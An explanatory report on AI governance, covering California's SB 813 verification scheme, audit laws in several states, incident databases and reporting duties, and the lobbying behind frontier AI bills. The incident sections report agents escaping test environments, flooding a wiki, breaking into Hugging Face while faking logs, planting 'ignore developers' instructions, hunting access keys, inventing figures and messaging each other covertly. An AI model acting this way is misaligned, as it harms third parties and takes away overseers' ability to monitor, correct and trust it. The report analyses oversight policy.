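Suppose a criminal used a certified model to defraud a pensioner. The pensioner could sue the criminal but not the developer, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the model escaped from a test and committed the fraud by itself, the developer would remain liable.

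Ball compares AI with electricity and the telephone. Nobody can sue a telephone company over a fraud committed on its lines, and he thinks a technology with as many uses as intelligence needs similar protection. He also doesn't trust courts to set safety standards, because judges and juries have no special knowledge of AI, victims tend to sue whichever company is richest, and about half of the money awarded goes to lawyers and other costs.

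The comparison is imperfect because AI developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, while a telephone company cannot stop its lines from carrying a fraud. The threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason to do this training well. Ball answers that the private body would hold developers to a higher standard of care before anyone was hurt. The trade therefore benefits the public only if the audits are at least as demanding as the lawsuits they replace.

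Ball explained his preference for private bodies in *On Private Governance*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He argued that nobody yet knows how to measure the safety of AI systems, so the first rules will probably be wrong and will need to change quickly. Governments have good reason to change rules slowly, since they can imprison people who break them. A private body has no such power and can experiment more freely. Ball admitted that this means trusting the AI field to help govern itself, which he called a risk worth taking.

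He credits part of the idea to a paper on "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. He notes that Anthropic is one of the companies the scheme would cover.

### Fathom finds a legislator

Ball wrote the framework as a fellow of Fathom, a nonprofit that was new in early 2025 and known for a series of AI workshops. Fathom became the sponsor of California's Senate Bill 813. In California, a bill's sponsor is the outside group that promotes it and helps its author. Fathom has also commissioned opinion polls on IVOs and donated to Brundage's think tank, AVERI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators, names Fathom as the sponsor but does not name Fathom's own funders. Readers of the analysis therefore could not tell whether anyone who paid for the campaign stood to gain from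 the bill.

Fathom had worked out its idea but needed a legislator to introduce it, and Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator, took it up. In February 2025 he had introduced a bill on how long occupational therapists must keep their records, and in March he replaced its entire text with a scheme for certifying AI. Ball's paper appeared a few weeks later, so the bill and the paper were developed at the same time. The bill gave developers broader protection. It shielded them from any claim for injury or property damage caused by a certified model, while Ball proposed shielding them only when someone else had misused the model.

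### Five versions of one bill

Legislators amended SB 813 eight times, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The table shows the main versions, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes their texts and the committees' analyses.

| Version | Who designates verifiers | What a verifier does | Effect on lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | Certifies models and applications | Certification is a defence to liability |
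| May 2025 | Attorney General | Certifies models and applications | Courts presume that a certified developer took reasonable care, unless evidence shows otherwise |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | Certifies models and applications | None |
| July 2026 | A state agency, using a commission's criteria | Judges whether systems go well beyond legal requirements | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
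| September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Assesses the risks of systems and models | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

Legislators weakened the liability protection first. Under the March text, a developer could defeat an injured person's claim by showing that a designated body, then called a multistakeholder regulatory organisation, had certified the model. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed the bill in April with amendments that turned this defence into a rebuttable presumption. An injured person could now win, but only with evidence that the developer had been careless despite its certificate. The amended bill also required the Attorney General to write conflict-of-interest rules for the private bodies.

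Staff of the Senate Appropriations Committee, which examines what bills cost, still described the bill as "a shield against liability" and warned that the presumption could make trials longer and more expensive for the state. The committee held the bill in May 2025, and it did not advance further that year.

In January 2026 McNerney removed the liability protection. This met the concern about the courts and took away the feature that lawyers for injured people had most reason to dislike, though the Consumer Attorneys of California still opposed the bill. The Appropriations Committee then let the bill through, and the Senate passed it by 31 votes to 7. But developers that volunteered for certification could now hope for little more than a better reputation, and TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, complained that the scheme "lacks clear incentives".

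The January version created a commission whose members could not work for an AI developer or own shares in one. The commission could cancel a verifier's designation if a model the verifier had approved caused the kind of harm the verifier was supposed to check for. McNerney dropped both provisions in June. The new commission would have seven members, two of them from businesses that develop or use AI, and would write two sets of standards. Ordinary auditors would check whether a system met the state's legal minimum, and IVOs, which the Assembly committee called "super-auditors", would judge whether it went substantially further.

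Several groups got something from the Assembly committee's amendments in July:

- Encode, an advocacy group for AI safety, objected that the governor would appoint most of the commission, so McNerney gave one appointment to the Speaker of the Assembly and one to the Senate Rules Committee.
- The accounting profession got a seat for a practising accountant, in place of the president of the state board that regulates accountants.
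- The California Chamber of Commerce, which doubted that seven people could understand every industry that uses AI, got a promise that the commission would follow existing auditing standards where practicable. It still wanted more changes.

The same amendments restored the liability provision in a much weaker form. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can tell the jury about its audit, but the injured person no longer starts at a disadvantage. The only reason given for this change in the committee's analysis is "stakeholder feedback".

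Appropriations staff in the Assembly estimated that the commission would probably cost tens of millions of dollars, and the state's Department of Technology complained that it would duplicate work under California's existing frontier AI law. On 24 August McNerney's amendments removed the commission and both sets of standards, leaving the public without a body to set out in writing what a safe system looks like. Cost and duplication probably explain the amendments, since they eliminated both problems.

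The definition of an IVO also changed in the last week. The text of 24 August defined an IVO as having no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assesses, but the word "financial" was removed two days later. A verifier may now take payment from that company at market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. Verifiers can therefore operate without a public fund, but one that earns most of its income from a single developer could qualify if the agency thinks it manages the conflict well.

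### What California enacted

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish how it will choose independent verification organizations (IVOs) and when it will suspend them. The law sets no date for the first designation. It does not require developers to hire an IVO, and the agency must state on its website that California is not endorsing any AI system. Designated IVOs must report each year on their methods and on relevant changes in their funding.

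The concessions reduced opposition to the bill. Nine organisations opposed it in January, including the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. By the final vote, the legislature's analysts listed one opponent, the Business Software Alliance. It argued that the market for AI audits was too young for a state scheme, and that courts might come to expect voluntary audits of every careful company. A company that skipped the audit could then look negligent, and the law would have more force than its text suggests.

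Anthropic supported the final bill. The company wrote that IVOs could "check the homework" of developers, and that California still needed to require independent evaluation. Such a requirement would be less of a burden for Anthropic than for developers with no outside evaluators. A state list of qualified evaluators also makes it easier for a developer to defend its choice of evaluator.

### A register of auditors

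California passed a companion law, AB 1405, in the same month. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee that reworked SB 813, wrote it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes the bill as it stood in July 2025. Before carrying out an AI audit required by state law, an auditor would have to enrol with the Government Operations Agency, pay a fee and provide a public description of its procedures. An auditor could not have a financial interest in a client beyond the fee for its work. It also could not take a job with a client within 12 months of an audit, or audit a company that had employed it in the previous 12 months. Members of the public could report misconduct through the agency's website.

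At that time no California law required private companies to have their AI audited, so the register would have listed auditors for work that no law yet required. Legislators had tried to require audits, but the Assembly committee lists several bills that lost their auditing requirements before they passed, including the frontier AI law of 2025. Industry groups argued that such requirements were premature because the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and had no agreed standards. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for auditors. Yet the Chamber of Commerce and TechNet also opposed AB 1405 and the early versions of SB 813, which were meant to build that framework. They said they preferred national and international standards, which a company operating in many states has good reason to want. But no such standards were ready, so waiting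 for them would also have delayed audits.

### Connecticut, Illinois, Virginia and Ohio

Other states acted in the same period. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) compare those states' measures in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* and report that the enacted version of AB 1405 gives auditors until 2029 to register.

| State | Status | Is verification compulsory? | Who approves verifiers | Risks covered |
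|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Enacted September 2026 | No | Government Operations Agency | Risks of AI systems and models in general |
| Connecticut | Enacted May 2026 | No; a pilot with up to five IVOs | Department of Consumer Protection | Risks and harms for which the state sets standards |
| Illinois | Enacted July 2026 | Yes, every year from 2028, for large frontier developers | Nobody | Catastrophic risk |
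| Virginia | Enacted April 2026 | No; a study of whether IVOs are useful | Nobody yet | None yet |
| Ohio | Introduced December 2025 | No | Attorney General | Whatever the verifier chooses to assess |

Connecticut's law is closest to the trade Ball originally proposed. A company that passes verification can use the result as "evidentiary support" if somebody sues it. This is less than the safe harbour Ball wanted, but it gives companies a concrete reason to volunteer. Under Ohio's bill, as in Ball's proposal, each verifier would choose its own field and could lose its licence if it stopped being independent or its methods became obsolete.

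Illinois requires audits instead of offering developers a service or a reward. Any developer of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an outside auditor every year, give it all the materials it reasonably needs and publish a summary of its findings. The state's Attorney General can read the full report. Because the audit is mandatory, a covered company with something to hide can't opt out, as it could under a voluntary scheme.

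Illinois requires each developer to write a safety framework and follow it, and the auditor checks only whether the developer has substantially complied. This should catch decoupling, such as when a company promises a test and never runs it. It is less likely to catch a company that carefully follows a weak framework, because developers largely write their own. Companies must hire an auditor, but Illinois has no list of approved ones. The law requires only that auditors be competent, free of financial ties to the companies and faithful to generally accepted auditing standards, which barely exist for frontier AI. California will have officially approved verifiers, but companies will not have to hire them. A federal bill, the FRONTIER AI Act, would combine compulsory assessments with licences.

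OpenAI and Anthropic, which already published frameworks and admitted some outside evaluators, supported the Illinois law.

### Would developers choose the most lenient verifier?

Ball wants several verifiers to compete. He argues that a single regulator tends to add rules over the years and has no rival to show that a cheaper or better method exists. Competing verifiers could try different methods, including AI systems that monitor other AI systems, and could specialise, for instance in openly released models. Fathom predicted a "race to the top", in which developers would seek approval from respected verifiers because it would help them win customers.

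But developers would choose their own verifier. Hadfield and Clark, in a passage Ball quotes, describe companies comparing regulators by the cost and efficiency of their services. A company that chooses this way will prefer a verifier that asks few questions. The people a model might harm would prefer a strict one, but they have no part in the choice.

Ball's safeguard is collective punishment. If two developers use the most lenient verifier and one releases a model that causes a major harm, the commission can cancel the verifier's licence, and both developers then lose their protection from lawsuits. Each developer therefore has a reason to avoid a verifier with careless clients.

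This might deter the worst verifiers. It would do less to deter ordinary leniency, because the commission would punish careful developers along with careless ones, and Ball expects it to act only after serious misconduct. The market for frontier models is also small. If three of the five largest developers used the same verifier, cancelling its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, so a commission might be reluctant to do it. A verifier's leniency may also stay hidden until something goes wrong, and by then the harm could be catastrophic.

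In California the safeguard has mostly disappeared along with the legal protection. A developer whose verifier loses its designation now loses only a credential and perhaps some help in court. Developers also have less reason to choose a lenient verifier, since its certificate now brings them little benefit. The remaining incentive is competition over reputation, which rewards strictness only if the people relying on a certificate can tell a strict verifier from a lenient one. Insurers and large corporate customers might learn to, because they lose money when they are wrong. The annual reports will help them a little, though verifiers may remove trade secrets and security details.

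A strict verifier can also give a lenient verdict if the developer controls what it sees. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the verifier write down in advance what evidence it needs, that a neutral authority settle disputes over access, and that "insufficient evidence" count as a valid result. A developer could then no longer get a clean report because information was missing. None of the state measures they compare includes such an authority, and none of these schemes has run long enough to show whether competition makes verifiers stricter or more lenient. Connecticut's pilot may give the first evidence, if it approves more than one verifier and publishes how often each one denies verification.

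### Which harms should verifiers look for?

Kalkar and colleagues also argue, more broadly, that lawmakers are designing IVOs around frontier companies and catastrophic risk (mass casualties or very large damage) and neglecting the harms AI already causes in ordinary use. Most organisations buy AI from somebody else. In one survey the paper cites, 91% of North American respondents said their organisation used AI in at least one business function. These organisations need to know whether a tool works for their own staff and customers, which they cannot learn from a test of whether the underlying model could help to build a weapon.

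Kalkar and colleagues argue that risk depends on use. An employer might use one model both to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and only the screening may need outside verification. A favourable finding about the model in one setting is weak evidence about its risk in another. The organisation using a tool also often lacks information an auditor would want. When Michigan's state auditor examined the algorithm that the unemployment agency used, the agency depended on its software supplier for the data and failed to provide it completely or on time. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want developers to be required to share information with verifiers who assess their customers' systems.

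All four authors work in AI evaluation. Their affiliations include Humane Intelligence and Civitaas Insights, and such organisations would have far more potential clients if verification covered every company that uses AI in a risky way. Their argument does not depend on their motives, but their own comparison of the laws supports only part of it. Illinois and the federal proposals concentrate on catastrophic risk, while California's law covers all AI systems, Connecticut's covers whatever harms the state sets standards for, and Ohio's bill leaves the choice to verifiers. The compulsory measures are the ones that concentrate on catastrophic risk. In California, verification is voluntary for organisations such as hospitals and employers.

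The people who prioritize catastrophic risk made their case before this paper appeared. Ball argues for starting with frontier companies because new and dangerous abilities are likely to appear there first, when society is least prepared for them. He adds that there are few such companies, so a government can oversee them without hiring many inspectors, and that smaller firms tend to copy their practices. In a June 2026 essay that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, Amodei argued that powerful models now resemble aircraft, which can kill many people if they are badly designed. He wanted compulsory outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Courts and regulators can correct the real damage a biased hiring tool does, but correction may be impossible after an engineered epidemic.

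This is a good reason to make frontier audits compulsory first, but a weaker reason to keep other audits voluntary, because the two kinds of audit need partly different people. Someone who audits hiring tools needs to know employment law and statistics, and would not otherwise be testing models for knowledge of pathogens. The two kinds of audit do compete for government money and attention, which are scarcer.

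Ball's trade also has a drawback for anyone who wants to extend it to everyday harms. He would let verifiers cover algorithmic bias only if certified companies received matching protection from civil rights lawsuits. If a certified tool rejected a job applicant because of her race, the certificate could then block her lawsuit. California's final law avoids this problem because it gives verified companies no legal immunity.

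## How AI incident reporting began and became compulsory

Some AI systems will fail even if verifiers are strict, and other developers and the public need to hear about it when they do. Volunteers and nonprofits were collecting such failures from news stories years before any government required companies to report them. The European Union, California and New York have since passed laws requiring some reports. Each scheme defines an incident differently, so an event that counts under one may not count under another.

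### Databases built from news stories

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, started the AI Incident Database with sponsorship from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by large technology companies. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) says that aviation inspired him. Incident reporting had helped make flying much safer, and McGregor wanted the product managers, risk officers and engineers who work on AI to learn from past failures in the same way. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) names a second model, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme in cybersecurity, which gives each known software flaw a standard identifier so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one.

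An entry begins when someone submits a public account of an event, usually a news story. An editor checks that it implicates an AI system in an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. If the event is new, it gets a number, and the first person to submit it gets the credit. Later accounts go under the same number, so readers can compare versions that disagree. McGregor's founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), explains that entries had no titles at first, partly because corporate and nonprofit participants would have struggled to agree on them. The editors have since added some titles, such as "Uber Autonomous Cars Running Red Lights" for incident 8.

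Classifying incidents is a separate and slower task. One scheme, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, records what kind of harm occurred and whether anyone could observe it. Another records what the system was for, how it worked and why it probably failed, and marks each answer as known or possible. By 2024 the database held more than 750 incidents, but annotators had applied the first scheme to only 214 of them and the second to 188.

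The database has always depended on funding from other organisations and on volunteers. Three of the five editors who wrote the 2024 paper worked for UL Research Institutes, a nonprofit that studies product safety, and two belonged to the Responsible AI Collaborative, the nonprofit that runs the database. They thanked 96 named submitters, who had sent in most of the raw material.

The other well-known collection is the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC). It also takes submissions from the public and makes its data free, but its scope is wider. According to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), it includes lost jobs, environmental damage and misleading marketing, and in September 2024 it listed 1,009 incidents and 411 broader issues. An engineer looking for a failure to avoid might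 find much of this irrelevant, but it is more useful to a campaigner or journalist who wants to know what AI companies have been criticised for.

### What press reports miss

A database of news stories includes only the incidents that journalists discovered and thought worth reporting. McGregor acknowledged in the paper that the incidents with the most coverage tend to be more damaging or sensational. The news may never cover a chatbot that gives thousands of people slightly wrong medical advice, or a dangerous failure inside a laboratory.

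Published stories also leave out details that would help engineers prevent a repeat. Paeth and colleagues describe accidents involving the same car model and driving system. One car may have braked for no reason and another may have misread a stop sign, but the reports often omit the cause, so the editors cannot distinguish between such failures. Paeth and colleagues add that even the developer may not know the cause, since logs can be incomplete and customers can change a system after buying it. A law requiring companies to report would therefore fill only some of the gaps.

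Incidents are also difficult to count. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. Some parents lost their children to foster care, and the government resigned. An editor could record this as one incident or as thousands, and nobody can say exactly when it began or ended. Any graph of "AI incidents per year" depends on many such choices.

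Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, see another weakness in who contributes to the AI Incident Database. Most of its top contributors come from civil society, whereas a similar American directory of dam failures draws on federal programmes, engineers and professional bodies. McGregor designed his database for companies, but they had little reason to add their own failures to it.

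### The OECD's monitor

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that develops shared policy standards, convened a group of experts on AI incidents. In 2023 the OECD launched a monitor that searches the web for news reports of these incidents. Language models do much of the work that editors do at the AI Incident Database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that the models sort events into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. An incident is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to certain harms, and a hazard is an event that could plausibly have led to an incident.

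Automation lets the OECD cover far more news than volunteers can read, but it still misses incidents the press doesn't report. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* argues that, because people report so few AI harms, even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds. This is plausible for totals but less reassuring for trends, since the count can rise just because journalists become more interested in AI.

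In 2025 the OECD also published a common reporting framework, a list of 29 criteria for describing an incident. A government can adapt the framework to its own laws and still produce reports that other governments can compare with their own.

The volunteers who edit the AI Incident Database had some influence on these developments through their contributions to intergovernmental work on definitions. They now plan to align their own category of "issues", meaning incidents that could happen but haven't yet, with the OECD's "hazards". This fits the pattern Rice and colleagues found, in which better-resourced organisations overtake small pioneers.

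### What the laws require

By July 2025, according to Wei and Heim, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting duties for general-purpose AI. China's 2023 rules require companies to report "illegal content" to the government, a priority for a state that censors the internet.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, to report serious incidents. It grew out of European product-safety law and, like a rule for faulty machinery, applies to the company that puts the product on the market. Serious incidents also include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a provider may have to report discrimination as well as an injury. The version of the Act adopted in 2024 set the duty to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems,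 and the reporting duty has little practical effect until those rules apply.

The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show that they meet its requirements by following a voluntary code of practice, whose safety chapter has applied since August 2025. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives the code's main reporting deadlines.

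In June 2025 a group of experts convened by Governor Newsom recommended a system for reporting harmful events, mainly those involving models already in public use. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), argued that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every bad outcome. That September Newsom signed SB 53, whose reporting duty took effect in January 2026. The duty applies to frontier developers, those that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations.

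New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Its requirements take effect in January 2027.

| Scheme | What a company must report | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread breaches | National market surveillance authorities | No publication required |
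| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 5 days for a breach; 15 for harm | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | Nothing |
| SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | California's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police | An anonymised annual summary |
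| RAISE Act | Safety incidents, on terms close to California's | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual reports from the office |

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: a catastrophe, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, or tampering with or theft of a model's weights that kills or injures someone. An analysis for the California Assembly puts the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In the fourth kind, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* quotes an exception for evaluations that the developer designed to provoke such behaviour.

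Amendments narrowed some of the bill's incident categories to events that "actually result in harm", according to a California Legislature analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the law's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Another California Assembly analysis describes an earlier version that sent reports to the Attorney General, who can take a company to court. The final version sends them to the Office of Emergency Services, which is used to dealing with fires and earthquakes and which companies probably find less threatening.

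A report to that office can be short. Counsel Stack's copy of the statute calls for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Members of the public can also file reports through the confidential portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. Both kinds of report are exempt from public-records requests. The first annual summary is due in 2027 and will not identify the models involved, as Johnson (2025) pointed out in CalMatters.

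There is no public count of the reports companies have filed under any of these laws. At a hearing in August 2026, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A lack of reports could mean that nothing serious has happened, that companies are breaking the law, or that the definition of an incident excludes the events that do happen.

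### Would an escape without injuries count?

Suppose a developer is testing an agent's programming skills on a computer with no internet connection. The agent finds a flaw in the test environment, gets online and posts notes on an abandoned forum, where an engineer discovers them the next day. Nobody is hurt, and the agent has not broken into anyone else's system.

California's law would probably not cover this, because the agent got out of control but did not kill or injure anyone. If it also edited its logs to hide the trip, the clause on deception might apply, but the developer would first judge whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that even a much worse incident, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local explains that the law covers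 incidents outside an evaluation, but the text exempts only evaluations meant to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking skills. A stricter official could have argued that the incident met the definition because the agents faked parts of their logs while attacking another company.

The result would probably be the same under the amended New York law. ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* describes the New York bill as it stood in 2025, when it required companies to report a potential risk of serious harm even before anything had happened. The escape would have been more likely to qualify under that version.

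Article 73 would not apply in Europe, because a programming agent in an internal test is not a high-risk product on the market and the escape caused none of the listed harms. The code of practice probably wouldn't cover it either. The Next Web examined a similar real case, in which OpenAI's agents filled a disused German wiki with posts, and concluded that it didn't fit cleanly into either of the code's main categories.

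The volunteers' definitions are wide enough to cover the escape. An editor at the AI Incident Database could enter it as a near harm or an issue, and the OECD's monitor could list it as a hazard. But both rely on public accounts, so they would record the escape only if the developer, or somebody who works there, made the engineer's discovery public.

Article 73 of the AI Act could require a report about a biased hiring tool, and both volunteer databases would accept a news story about it, but SB 53 would not cover the tool however many applicants it rejected. EU lawmakers wanted to protect consumers and citizens from products, while California's feared mass casualties. Neither group wrote its definition of an incident with a harmless but alarming escape in mind.

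### OpenAI's own reports

The German wiki incident made this gap public. On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a site that had received some 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day, OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters' sources said the company had known for weeks. OpenAI told Gizmodo that its legal team had not discouraged an investigation. On 9 September, US senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Sam Altman expressing "serious alarm" about agents hijacking public websites.

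A week later OpenAI published the framework and six reports. The company told Fried and Sabin (2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*) that any employee may flag a suspected case to its safety and alignment teams, which review cases and sort them into three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, especially those involving other companies, have no fixed deadline. Employees who think the reviewers have wrongly kept an incident private can appeal to senior leaders.

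The reports contain details that newspapers rarely get. In one, an unreleased model wrote instructions into summaries of its own work, including instructions to ignore messages from developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another, a model searched public code for other people's access keys, then made up earnings figures when it could not retrieve the real ones. Agents in separate training runs used an internal software store as a message board. None of these cases would clearly qualify under SB 53. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* notes that OpenAI's rules are broader, because an incident need not cause harm or be part of a pattern.

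OpenAI had several reasons to report incidents itself. It had just learned what happens when outsiders publish first. By reporting an incident itself, the company can explain the cause and its response in the same document, and decide what counts as an incident and how much to reveal. OpenAI also largely controlled the timing. One of the six reports concerned uploads in October 2025 and January 2026, so the public learned of the October uploads about eleven months after they happened.

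A company that reports early can also influence the rules that others will have to follow. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that he hoped the reports would help "inform shared standards and regulations". OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That description fits the Hugging Face break-in, but it would not cover the posts on the wiki or most of the six cases that OpenAI had chosen to publish.

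The public gets more from this arrangement than from any of the laws so far, but it has to trust OpenAI's selection of cases. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reported the company's warning that the reports do not show how often its models misbehave. The six cases might be most of what the staff found or a small sample. An outsider with access to the company's records could tell which, and Anthropic has said that the embedded evaluators it is admitting can report incidents, according to CNA.

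### How far does the aviation comparison hold?

American pilots can report mistakes, including their own, to a system that NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and the FAA generally doesn't punish pilots for unintentional violations they report promptly. A pilot who nearly landed on the wrong runway therefore has good reason to report it. A separate public body investigates crashes and can examine the wreckage without the airline's consent.

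Wei and Heim found this division of labour in other industries. A reporting system can help people learn or hold companies to account, but few systems do both, because people who expect a fine keep quiet. They suggest building a separate system for each purpose, and recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people. The FAA has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes, for groups such as flight attendants, technicians and air traffic controllers. By one estimate, its reporting channels capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, but nobody could make such an estimate for AI agents that leave their test environments.

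California's scheme offers some of the secrecy of aviation incident reporting but little of its protection for those who report. The statute keeps reports from the public, but the Office of Emergency Services may pass them to other state agencies or the federal government, and nothing in the statute's reporting section prevents a report from being used against the company that filed it. This matters because the Attorney General announced an investigation of OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. According to ITPro, the fine for a first violation of SB 53 is at most $1 million. A frontier developer could lose much more in a lawsuit, so its lawyers may well advise it not to report an event when it is unclear whether the event qualifies.

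No public body has the job of investigating incidents, either. The law requires the Office of Emergency Services to review reports, not to reconstruct what happened. Outside researchers did investigate the Hugging Face attack, but only on OpenAI's terms. Mission Local reported that they studied 18 days of activity, although the company had noticed irregularities earlier, and that they agreed not to examine how well it had responded.

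It is also harder to keep AI developers anonymous than pilots. Leaving the name off a pilot's report protects its author because there are thousands of pilots, but only a few companies train frontier models, and a reader would often recognise the company from a description of the incident. If the state removes enough detail to hide the company, other developers may learn little from what is left.

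The comparison fits individual employees better than companies. An engineer who sees a monitoring system fail is in much the same position as a pilot who sees a fault, and SB 53 protects some staff who report serious risks. OpenAI's internal process also lets employees flag cases, but the company judges them itself. A channel closer to the pilots' would let staff at any developer report near misses to a body that cannot punish anyone. Bills in Congress have proposed a voluntary system at NIST, which has no power to fine AI companies. Such a system would help people learn from incidents but leave accountability to the compulsory schemes. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Trust but Verify*, a report on implementing SB 53, that California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

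## How companies and campaigners shape American frontier AI bills

The California law SB 53, which includes a duty to report AI incidents, replaced a much stronger bill. Companies and campaign groups fought over both bills, then over similar ones in New York and Illinois. Since 2025 they have also fought over whether Congress should override state laws.

### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were the youth-led group Encode, the California arm of the Economic Security Project, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which warns of AI catastrophes. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It would also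 have barred them from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing such harm.

Google, Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's SB 1047. They argued that it would hold developers responsible for what other people did with their models, and that Congress should make such rules instead. Elon Musk supported the bill. Anthropic sought changes, telling legislators in July 2024 that the state should punish companies whose carelessness led to a catastrophe, but should not enforce safety practices before any harm had occurred. It also objected to a planned state agency for frontier models. In August, State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, dropped the agency and limited the Attorney General's power to sue before any harm. Anthropic then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse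 it.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them, so a small but dangerous model could escape the rules. He also announced that a group of experts would help the state develop better rules. One of the group's three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill. By choosing the experts, Newsom could influence the next bill.

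Besides incident reporting, the group's California Report on Frontier AI Policy (June 2025) recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices, that outsiders check those practices and that the law protect whistleblowers. It advised against using computing power alone to decide which developers to cover. It did not argue for or against any particular bill.

### What SB 53 kept

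Wiener's next bill, SB 53, began in early 2025 with whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. He added duties for developers that summer, after the expert group had published its report. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), whose president was one of the group's leaders, observed that state bills had moved from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

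| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (enacted 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish one | Write, follow and publish one, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year | None |
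| Incident reports | To the Attorney General | To the Office of Emergency Services |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, or 30% for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation |

Newsom was responsible for the largest changes. Wiener needed his signature, so he left SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases and its shutdown requirement out of SB 53. The experts gave both men a new starting point in transparency, which Newsom could accept without seeming to reverse his veto of SB 1047. A version of SB 53 still required audits, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote, as industry groups wanted. The sponsors, who now included the Secure AI Project, kept the whistleblower protections and obtained the country's first legal duty to publish a frontier safety framework.

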